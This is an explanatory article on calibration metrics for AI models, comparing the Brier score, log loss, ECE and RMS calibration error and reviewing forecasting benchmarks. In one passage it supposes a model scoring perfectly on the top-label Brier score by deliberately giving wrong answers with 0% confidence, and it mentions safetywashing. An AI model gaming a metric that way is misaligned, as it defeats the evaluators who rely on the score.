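# Calibration metrics for AI models: which ones rise with accuracy and which measure something separate

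## What calibration is, and why anyone wants to measure it apart from accuracy

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a predictor is and how often it turns out to be right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The same test applies to an AI model that answers questions. Its accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly, and its confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer being correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate the requirement with 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8: about 80 of them should be correct. Written out, perfect calibration means that for every confidence level p,

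P(the answer is correct, given that confidence = p) = p.

Researchers can't check this directly because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and a test has a limited number of questions, so few answers share exactly the same confidence. Instead, they group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots each group's accuracy against its average confidence. The table below lists the values for one such diagram, based on an invented model that answers 1,000 questions.

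| Average confidence in the group | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 0 points |
| 65% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 10 points |
| 75% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 10 points |
| 85% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 15 points |
| 95% | 400 | 320 | 80% | 15 points |

On a plot of accuracy against confidence, a perfectly calibrated model's points would lie on the diagonal. This model's points start there and then drop below it. Overall, it gets 700 questions right, an accuracy of 70%, but its average confidence is 82%, so it is overconfident by 12 percentage points.

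Real models show the same tendency, though less neatly. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models six sets of questions and had them give probabilities with their answers. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, an overconfidence of nine points, but the gap varied widely between question sets. On science trivia and on reading passages from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, every model except the small Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident. On the hardest version of a task about life expectancy, the models gave an average probability of 34.2% when the true chance was 9.6%. A model that is ten points overconfident on half its questions and ten points underconfident on the other half has an overall overconfidence of zero but is still badly calibrated, so overconfidence needs to be measured within groups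 of questions as well as overall.

### Being right, matching the numbers, and sorting the answers

Accuracy is how often a model is right, and calibration is how closely its confidence matches its success rate. People often confuse calibration with a third property, how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify errors because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

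The invented model in the table has the same accuracy as the always-70% model and is 12 points overconfident, but it is more useful for some purposes. Keeping only its answers in the 95% group would leave 400 answers and lower the error rate from 30% to 20%. With the always-70% model, any confidence threshold keeps either every answer or none. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme example in a footnote. On questions with two possible answers, a system that guesses at random and always gives 50% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

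Two models can be almost equally accurate but differ widely in calibration, so measuring accuracy alone can miss the difference. In LifeEval, a life-expectancy task from Michael and colleagues, the prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and gives the chance that its guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the real chance from US Social Security life tables. Even the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time, which leaves little room for one model to beat another. Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses had a 53.8% chance of success on average, and its average confidence was 53.4%. Claude Haiku 3's guesses had a 53.0% chance, but its average confidence was 79.8%.

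Accuracy can also rise while calibration gets worse. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer image classifier designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on small pictures in 100 categories. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. The average gap across groups was 16.5 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for LeNet.

A repair called temperature scaling then cut the ResNet's gap from 16.5 points to 1.3. A classifier first gives each option a raw score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by the same number before that step. Researchers fit the number on examples they have set aside. A value above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a value below 1 raises it. The option with the highest score stays highest, so the model's answers and accuracy do not change.

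*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats the order of answers by confidence as fixed under temperature scaling, so that any measure based on that order stays the same too. This is exactly true with two options per question, but with four, the order can change when confidence levels are close. For example, suppose one answer has 51% confidence and its three rivals share the rest equally, while another has 50% and its main rival has 49%. Dividing the raw scores by 2 lowers the first answer to 37% but the second only to 46%, which reverses their order. Still, temperature scaling mostly changes how well confidence matches accuracy, and it doesn't change accuracy at all. It is therefore the clearest demonstration that a model can become better calibrated without getting better at answering the questions.

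### Where a language model's confidence comes from

An image classifier produces a probability with every label, but a language model produces text, so researchers have to decide what to count as its confidence.

The most direct way to measure a language model's confidence is to use the probabilities behind its text. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so many researchers use the geometric mean per token instead. A variant called P(True) shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and takes the probability the model assigns to the word "true". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares P(True) with two other methods, which ask the model to state a percentage or to pick a phrase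 on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Stated confidence has a practical advantage because many companies do not release their models' token probabilities. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the most common answer appears, or observe whether the model hedges or declines to answer.

The same model can be overconfident by one measure of confidence and well calibrated by another. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one indisputable answer each, and measured calibration on it in two ways. When they asked OpenAI's models, including o1-preview, to state their confidence as a percentage, accuracy was well below the stated figure. When they asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence,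 o1-preview was roughly calibrated.

On the same questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 35.0% of the time and GPT-4o 1.0%. Sonnet got fewer questions right overall (28.9% against 38.2%) but a larger share of those it attempted (44.5% against 38.0%). *What Hallucinations Have We Measured* (2026) reports that when models decline or admit ignorance, the confidence they state is almost always near zero, so the percentage adds little in those cases. The same models state high confidence in their wrong answers, where a warning would be useful.

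Training partly explains why the readings differ. A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not tuned further. Most models that people use have also gone through preference fine-tuning, which trains them toward outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer. Two common forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Tian and colleagues point out that RLHF encourages a model to concentrate probability on the preferred answer instead of matching how often each answer is right. They therefore tested whether stated percentages would be better calibrated than answer probabilities, which they estimated from ten samples per question. For ChatGPT on trivia questions, the calibration error was 0.068 for stated confidence and 0.140 for answer probabilities. For Claude 1 on science questions, stated confidence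 had the higher error, at 0.265 compared with 0.216.

The token probability a model gives an answer depends on the text that precedes it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. They held each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text in front of the answer when they read its token probability. The average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this difference reversed whether stated or token confidence looked better calibrated. These were mostly small models, although the shift also appeared in larger ones of up to 72 billion parameters. A claim that a model "is calibrated" therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of confidence and the prompt.

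### Why keep it separate from accuracy

One practical reason to measure calibration separately is that a hospital that sends a model's doubtful answers to a doctor needs the model to be less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Two models can both be right 90% of the time, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, but the one whose confidence tracks its correctness is much more useful, because its low confidence warns users about likely errors.

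Safety researchers have another reason to measure calibration apart from accuracy, because a safety score can rise when a model simply becomes more capable overall. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) observe that greater general capability, roughly a model's performance on ordinary tasks, may help a model avoid mistakes but may also let it do more damage if people misuse it or lose control of it. Raising a safety score by increasing general capability therefore has an unclear effect on safety. They call the added capability a capabilities externality.

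Truthfulness is one of their examples. They write that a model can be made more truthful by raising its accuracy, its calibration or its honesty. A model is honest in this sense if it asserts only what it believes to be true, whether or not it is right. Raising accuracy advances general capability, so they advise researchers who want a clear gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty.

Suppose a company reports that its new model scores better than last year's on a measure of trustworthiness that improves whenever models get stronger. Because the new model is stronger, its score would have gone up even if the company had done no safety work. The improvement may be real and welcome, but it cannot show that the safety work had any effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for safety research to improve safety "more than it would have been improved by default", and for researchers to report the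 effect on capability next to the effect on safety.

Some might object that safety researchers need capable models to study, so advancing capability is part of their job. One reply is that plenty of other people are already doing that, and safety researchers can use the results. This argument is about where to spend effort, and it holds even if advancing capability isn't bad.

It also does not require a safety measure to be unrelated to capability. They plot the example of anomaly detection, an image classifier's ability to notice inputs unlike anything it was trained on. Among ordinary classifiers, the more accurate ones are also better at this. Some methods nevertheless improve it without changing accuracy much, and they appear as points above the trend. Researchers need to know the trend so that they can find methods that beat it.

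How closely a calibration score follows accuracy depends on its formula. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 recent models and concluded that accuracy and calibration diverge, partly because the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. That is weak evidence, because the paper measured calibration with the Brier score, which itself has an accuracy component, and the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had the same score to three decimals as the winner, Claude Opus 4.6. Stronger evidence is that five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing with a constant 25% confidence would have on these four-option questions, several of them despite reasonable accuracy.

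AI developers rarely publish calibration results for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine releases: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine give results on dozens of capability and safety tests, but none gives a calibration result. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did compare calibration before and after RLHF. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe their review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases, so it does not rule out published calibration results from recent developers.

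They attribute the omission to convention, since measuring calibration would take little extra work. Most of the benchmarks in those reports already mark each answer right or wrong, and a calibration score needs only one more number per answer, the model's confidence. Outside researchers currently do most of that measuring. For many commercial models, they have no token probabilities and must rely on the confidence percentages in the models' responses.

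## The Brier score and its accuracy component

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so lower scores are better. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. Researchers often report it when they test the calibration of AI models, partly because they can calculate it without sorting answers into groups. It measures accuracy as well as calibration, so a model's score improves when its confidence moves closer to its success rate and also, often by much more, when the model gets more answers right.

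### Two versions of the score

The top-label version uses only the model's confidence in its chosen answer, c. The outcome y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = average of (c − y)².

A correct answer given with 80% confidence adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and a wrong one given with the same confidence adds 0.8² = 0.64. Scores run from 0 to 1. This version suits language models that state a single confidence figure, and *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies it to models' ratings of their own answers.

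The full-vector version uses the probabilities of all the options. For each option, it squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), then adds up the squares. Suppose a model gives four options 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. If the 70% option is correct, the score for that question is 0.12. If one of the others is correct, it is 1.32. The score ranges from 0 to 2, as *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) notes, but some researchers also divide it by the number of options, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) does in its formula. Guessing evenly among four options therefore scores 0.75 without the division and 0.1875 with it. With two options, the undivided full-vector score is exactly double the top-label score.

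### Splitting the score into calibration and accuracy

To see where accuracy enters the top-label score, take all the answers that share the same confidence c, and let q be the share of them that are correct. The correct answers each add (1 − c)² and the wrong ones each add c², so the group's average is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = c² − 2qc + q = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

Averaging over all the groups, weighted by their size, gives

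Brier score = average of (c − q)² + average of q(1 − q).

The average of (c − q)² is the squared calibration error, whose square root is the RMS calibration error. It is zero only if confidence matches the success rate in every group. The average of q(1 − q) is the refinement term, the part of the score that remains when calibration is perfect. It is zero only if the answers in each group are all correct or all incorrect.

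The refinement term splits again. The average of q over all the groups is the model's accuracy, a. The average of q² is a² plus the variance of q, which is the resolution: how far the true success rate varies between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. The refinement term is therefore a − a² − resolution, and the whole score is

Brier score = squared calibration error + a(1 − a) − resolution.

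Researchers call this the Murphy decomposition, after Allan Murphy's 1973 paper. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the version for grouped forecasts. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), DeGroot and Fienberg formalised the comparison of forecasters by refinement in 1983. The equation is exact when every answer in a group has the same confidence, and approximate when a group covers a range such as 80% to 90%.

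If every answer has its group's average confidence, the invented model with 1,000 answers, 70% accuracy and 82% average confidence has a Brier score of 0.0165 + 0.21 − 0.009 = 0.2175. The always-70% model scores slightly better, at 0.21, because it is perfectly calibrated. If the overconfident model's confidence were corrected in every group, its score would drop to 0.201, better than the always-70% model's.

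Resolution measures how much the success rate varies with the predicted probability, but not whether it rises or falls. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier whose predictions are always the opposite of the truth. This classifier has the highest possible resolution and the worst possible calibration term, 1.

Three models that each give the same confidence to every answer show how strongly accuracy affects the score. They have no resolution, so each model's refinement term is a(1 − a), where a is its accuracy.

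| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Squared calibration error | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, more accurate | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Calibrated, less accurate | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The overconfident model gives every answer 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.10, far better than the 0.24 of the perfectly calibrated model with 60% accuracy (lower is better). Its calibration gap of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to its score, because the gap is squared, while its higher accuracy lowers the score by 0.15. Even if the 90% accurate model gave every answer just 52% confidence, a gap of 38 points, it would score 0.234, which is still better than 0.24.

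*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) makes a similar comparison for medical risks. If a patient's true risk is 10% and the forecast is 20%, the error adds 0.01 to the expected score. If the true risk rises from 10% to 20% and the forecast still matches it, the expected score rises by 0.07. The 10-point rise in risk makes the outcome harder to predict, and it raises the expected score seven times as much as the 10-point forecast error.

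A low Brier score limits how miscalibrated a model can be. The refinement term is never negative, so the RMS calibration error can't exceed the square root of the Brier score. A score of 0.01 means the error is at most 10 percentage points, but a score of 0.10 allows an error of up to about 32 points, which is too loose a limit to be much use.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in its title to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. A developer could do this by reporting a better Brier score as progress on calibration.

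### When greater accuracy makes the score worse

Greater accuracy doesn't always improve the top-label score. For a calibrated model with accuracy a and no resolution, the score is a(1 − a), which rises until accuracy reaches 50% and then falls. If a calibrated model gives its chosen answer probability a and divides the rest evenly among the other three options, its expected full-vector score is 1 − a² − (1 − a)²/3. This score falls steadily as accuracy rises from 25%, the lowest accuracy possible for a calibrated model that picks its most probable option.

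| Accuracy and confidence | Top-label score | Full-vector score, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.048 | not possible |
| 25% | 0.188 | 0.750 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.667 |
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.587 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.187 |

The top-label score can improve as accuracy falls because it measures how well a model predicts whether its answer is right, and a model that is nearly always wrong can predict that easily. A model could even get a perfect top-label score by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. This would not work with the full-vector score, because a model must put its probability on the correct option to score well.

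The reversal affects difficult tests with open-ended answers. On SimpleQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy is 28.9% and GPT-4o's is 38.2%. If two models had these accuracies and each always gave its own accuracy as its confidence, both would be perfectly calibrated, but the less accurate one would get the better (lower) Brier score, 0.205 compared with 0.236.

Random guessing among four options with 25% confidence, the baseline used in ConfidenceBench, has a top-label Brier score of 0.1875. A calibrated model that gets 60% right and always gives 60% confidence has a worse score, 0.24. A model that scores worse than the random-guessing baseline may therefore be poorly calibrated, or it may just have middling accuracy and little resolution.

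### The case for combining accuracy and calibration

The main argument for the Brier score is that it rewards honest probabilities. Suppose an answer has probability q of being right and the model reports p. By the same algebra as before, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only the first term, so the expected score is lowest only when p = q. A score with this property is called strictly proper. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* credits Gneiting and Raftery (2007) with establishing this property for the Brier score.

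Many reasonable-looking scores are not strictly proper, including the average absolute error, as Hoessly points out. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, honestly reporting 70% gives an expected absolute error of 0.42, while reporting 100% gives only 0.30. Training a model on that score would therefore teach it to overstate its confidence.

People who use a model's answers also benefit from both accuracy and calibration. Suppose a user acts on an answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold t. Acting on a right answer earns her 1 − t, acting on a wrong one costs her t, and ignoring an answer earns nothing. At a probability of exactly t she breaks even, so this is the right threshold for her. Other users face different costs and have different thresholds. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the benefit per answer comes to

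(accuracy − top-label Brier score) / 2.

The benefit to users is 0.405 for the calibrated model with 90% accuracy, 0.40 for the overconfident one and 0.18 for the calibrated model with 60% accuracy. For a typical user in this range, the Brier score correctly ranks the overconfident model above the less accurate one. The formula also shows why the top-label score alone can mislead below 50% accuracy. As accuracy rises in that range, the score worsens, but more slowly than accuracy grows, so the benefit to users still rises.

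The average hides the results for users for whom mistakes are very harmful. Someone who acts only on answers with at least 95% confidence would act on everything the overconfident model produces. Over 100 answers, she would gain 4.5 from the 90 right ones and lose 9.5 on the 10 wrong ones, a net loss of 5. The calibrated model with 60% accuracy would never reach her threshold, so she would ignore it and lose nothing. That model is safer for her despite its much worse Brier score.

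The Brier score also reflects resolution, or how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, which calibration error does not measure. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways to read a language model's confidence: the figure it states, signals inside the model, and agreement between repeated answers. Their expected calibration errors (ECE, the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy) were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, but agreement between answers had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. The comparison is rough because the pooled results used different questions for each signal.

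### Log loss and the Brier skill score

Log loss, another common score, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, and it combines accuracy and calibration for the same reason. In a group of answers with success rate q, even a confidence of exactly q leaves an average loss of −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is large when q is near 50% and small when it is near 100%. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) derives the split into uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration for a family of losses that includes squared error and log loss.

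The calibrated models with 90% and 60% accuracy have top-label log losses of 0.325 and 0.673. A model that is 90% accurate but gives 99% confidence scores 0.470, which also beats the calibrated 60% model. At 99.9% confidence its loss is 0.692, which is worse than the calibrated 60% model's, and at 100% its loss is infinite. Log loss penalizes near-certain mistakes far more than the Brier score does.

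Researchers often avoid infinite losses by setting a minimum probability, or floor. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting systems, uses 0.001. With that floor, the model that is 90% accurate and always certain scores 0.691, slightly worse than the calibrated 60% model. With a floor of 0.01, it would score 0.461, much better than the 60% model. The ranking can therefore depend on the floor, a setting few readers would notice.

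Subtracting the loss a model should expect under its own probabilities from its actual loss can remove much of the accuracy component. Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025) propose this difference as a calibration measure in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*. It is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. Both calibrated models score zero, and the 90% accurate model with 99% confidence scores 0.41. However, positive and negative values can cancel out, and a prediction of 50% scores zero whatever the outcome.

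The Brier skill score deals with a different problem, which is that some sets of questions are easier to score well on than others. It compares a model with a simple reference:

Brier skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score / reference's Brier score).

The usual reference gives every question the same probability, the overall frequency of the outcome. A skill score of zero means no improvement on the reference, and a positive score means some improvement. Hoessly's simulations show why a reference helps. One model estimated each person's risk of osteoporosis, which 7% of people in the data had, and overstated every risk by 10 percentage points. Another gave the exact probability that each person smoked, and 26.3% did. The biased model had the better Brier score, 0.064 compared with 0.168, because osteoporosis was rarer than smoking. Dividing by the reference scores ranks the perfect model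 higher, with a skill score of about 0.13 compared with 0.02 for the biased one.

When the outcome is whether the model's own answer is correct, the reference is a(1 − a), and the skill score becomes (resolution − squared calibration error) / a(1 − a). Both calibrated models in the three-model table score zero, and the overconfident one scores −0.11 and comes last. However, the skill score still depends on resolution, and a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy lowers it more at high accuracy, where the denominator is small.

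If the outcome is an event in the world, every model tested on the same questions has the same reference score. Dividing by that score makes scores from different question sets easier to compare, but it can't change how the models rank on the same questions.

### What forecasting benchmarks show

One of the main uses of the Brier score for AI models is to evaluate forecasts, which typically give the probability that an event will happen. With only two outcomes, the score is the same whether it is calculated from the probability of "yes" or the confidence in the likelier answer, because a 20% chance of "yes" is an 80% chance of "no". The decomposition changes if researchers group forecasts by the probability of "yes", as they usually do. An uncertainty term based on how often the answer is "yes" then replaces a(1 − a), and this term is the same for all forecasters on the same questions. A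 forecaster who knows more scores better through higher resolution instead.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which takes its questions from Kalshi, a regulated US market where people trade on future events. Five models answered 300 yes-or-no questions that the market settled after October 1, 2025. The paper reports the Brier score and ECE side by side, but a closer look at the answers casts doubt on most of these results.

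| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Skill score | ECE | Stated 50% or more | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 0.057 | 0.120 | 123 | 109 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | −0.446 | 0.298 | 222 | 81 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.346 | −0.437 | 0.297 | 180 | 72 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3% | 0.433 | −0.799 | 0.395 | 299 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | −0.407 | 0.284 | 257 | 96 |

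Nel concludes that accuracy and calibration are largely decoupled, since the models have similar accuracy but very different ECE. The prompt asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" and then to give its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure of 50% or more 299 times but answered "yes" only 69 times, so at least 230 of those figures accompanied a "no". It probably gave its confidence in its own answer instead, in which case the scoring counted "no, with 95% confidence" as a 95% forecast of "yes".

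Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek show the same pattern, but Claude hardly does. If GPT-5.2's figures are its confidence in its own answers, they average 80.1% against an accuracy of 65.3%. That would make it overconfident by about 15 points, much less than an ECE of 0.395 suggests. KalshiBench therefore can't establish how these five models rank in calibration, or whether extended reasoning makes calibration worse, as Nel suggests.

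Claude's Brier score of 0.227 is the sum of a calibration term (0.020) and an uncertainty term (0.241), minus a resolution term (0.034). Perfect calibration would lower the score only to 0.207, because most of it reflects events that Claude could not tell apart.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) found similar results in a larger test, which gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, without access to search. On events from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while a constant forecast equal to the share of events that happened scored about 0.216. The calibration term for Claude Opus was only 0.012.

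The decomposition also shows how the Brier score can improve when forecasting does not. Opus's score improved from 0.207 on events up to the end of 2024 to 0.193 on later ones. Its calibration term fell by 0.011, but a 0.014 drop in resolution more than offset that gain. The overall score improved because the uncertainty term fell by 0.018, as outcomes were less evenly balanced on the later questions.

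Newer Claude models did not forecast better in this test. Sonnet 4.6 did not differ significantly from Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.6 may even have had an advantage from its training data, since 480 of the questions that both Sonnet models answered were settled between their training cutoffs. But the larger of two Qwen models beat the smaller by 0.024.

Comparisons over a wider range of models show a clearer link with capability. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, continually collects new questions from prediction markets and public data. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports that, across 23 models, ForecastBench Brier scores have a rank correlation of 0.681 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score built from many benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the more capable model was always the better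 forecaster. The correlation is substantial but allows exceptions, and models separated by a small upgrade within one family may be too similar to show the trend.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) found that, on multiple-choice tests, the Brier score correlated more strongly with pretraining compute than accuracy did. The Brier score will therefore tend to improve as developers build larger models, whether or not they work on calibration.

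ForecastBench adjusts its scores for difficulty so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions. For market questions, it measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price, according to *The copier line*. The leaderboard then converts the result to a scale on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, as Epoch AI explains. The adjustment does not separate calibration from resolution, so a forecaster could rank higher because of better calibration or better resolution.

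AI systems have improved quickly on this combined measure. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) ranked superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, ahead of every model. Their adjusted score was 0.081, while the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Many of these systems combine several models with search tools, so their scores don't describe a single model. The superforecasters' answers also date from 2024 and cover different questions. The institute acknowledges this weakness, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) criticises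 it, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human superforecasters.

The link between capability and forecasting scores can even change direction. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models about the future of simulated worlds in a strategy game. More capable models had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions (correlation 0.45). They also asked for ranges of possible values, such as how much money a civilisation would have, and scored them with the continuous ranked probability score, which works like a Brier score added up over every possible threshold. More capable models did worse on these forecasts at the longest time horizon (correlation −0.42, with a wide uncertainty range of −0.72 to −0.02).

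The more capable models had raised their upper estimates to follow rapid growth, so those estimates were far too high when growth collapsed. Scoring forecasts only on whether a total will pass one particular level barely captures this error, because the score doesn't depend on how far above that level the upper estimate lies. Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in 1,339 series of US measles cases from 1928 to 1962. At 20 weeks ahead, the correlation with capability was −0.41 for the full range of values, while the Brier score at a single threshold showed almost no relationship with capability.

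## Expected and RMS calibration error, and the links to accuracy that remain

Expected calibration error (ECE) and RMS calibration error measure only the gap between confidence and success rate. They still depend partly on accuracy, although researchers often treat them as independent of it because they leave out the refinement term, through which accuracy enters the Brier score. Both errors grow with the distance between a model's average confidence and its accuracy, and an accurate model cannot be overconfident by much. Random noise also inflates the measured error most at middling accuracy.

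### The two formulas

Both errors combine the gaps from a reliability diagram into one number. Each group of answers, usually called a bin, counts in proportion to its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |confidence − accuracy|

RMS calibration error = √( sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × (confidence − accuracy)² )

The table applies both formulas to the invented model with 1,000 answers, 70% accuracy and 82% average confidence.

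| Average confidence | Share of answers | Gap | Share × gap | Share × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65% | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| 75% | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| 85% | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.030 | 0.0045 |
| 95% | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.060 | 0.0090 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.120 | 0.0165 |

The ECE is 12 points, and the RMS calibration error is the square root of 0.0165, or 12.8 points. They are close because the gaps are similar in size. A model that is perfectly calibrated on 80% of its answers and 60 points overconfident on the rest also has an ECE of 12 points, but its RMS error is 26.8 points. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never lower than the ECE, and the two are equal only if the gap is the same size in every bin.

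Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) use the squared version in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* because extremely poorly calibrated predictions tend to do more harm. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) also recommend it in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, but their results are mixed. They ranked ten models per dataset with many calibration measures and checked how well the rankings agreed. On small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), measures that square the gaps had an average rank correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.43 for those that use absolute gaps. On handwritten digits, the squared measures had the lower average, 0.19 compared with 0.35.

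### How the choice of bins changes the result

The most common method divides the confidence scale into 15 bins of equal width. Modern image classifiers assign very high confidence to most pictures, so nearly all their answers fall in the top one or two bins. The alternative sorts the answers by confidence and puts the same number in each bin. These equal-count bins are narrow where the model gives many answers and wide where it gives few, so a wide bin can combine quite different confidence levels.

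Nixon and colleagues tested how much the number of bins mattered by ranking several recalibration methods for one CIFAR-10 classifier with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The rankings from different numbers of bins had an average correlation of 0.59 when the bins were equal-count and 0.37 when they were equal-width. Switching from ordinary ECE to a version that differed only in using equal-count bins moved temperature scaling from first to fifth of eight methods.

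A bin can hide errors when it contains both overconfident and underconfident answers. In an example from the appendix of the same paper, a model gives 450 answers with 52% confidence, all wrong, and 550 answers with 58% confidence, all right. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 answers fall between 50% and 60%. Average confidence is 55.3% and accuracy is 55%, so ECE is only 0.3 points. With twenty bins, a boundary at 55% separates the two sets of answers and ECE rises to 46.5 points. Ten equal-count bins would give 42.3 points.

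Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that when the test set is large enough for random noise not to matter, averaging within bins can lower the measured error but never raise it. They also prove that, for any fixed set of bins, a model can have a binned error of zero and a true RMS error of at least 49 points. The gap is rarely that large for real models. For an image classifier they had already recalibrated, they measured an error of about 2 points with 15 bins, but found with finer bins that it was at least twice as high.

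### Top-label and class-wise errors

The calculations so far are top-label. Kumar and colleagues give a medical example of why the probabilities of the other options can matter. A system gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumor, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The doctor needs the 10% to be right, but a top-label error doesn't measure it because aggressive cancer isn't the top answer.

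A class-wise error includes these probabilities. For each option, or class, it compares the probability the model gives that class with how often the class is correct, then averages the errors over all classes. Nixon and colleagues call the version with equal-width bins static calibration error and the version with equal-count bins adaptive calibration error.

Class-wise calibration error can look small simply because it is averaged over many classes. For any one class, the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency can't be larger than the average probability the model gives the class plus the share of questions for which the class is correct. Over all K classes, the probabilities add up to 1 and so do the shares, so the gaps add up to at most 2 and their average is at most 2/K. This limit is 0.5 for four classes and 0.002 for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection.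 On ImageNet, a model that was always certain and always wrong would have a top-label ECE of 100 points but a class-wise error of 0.2 points.

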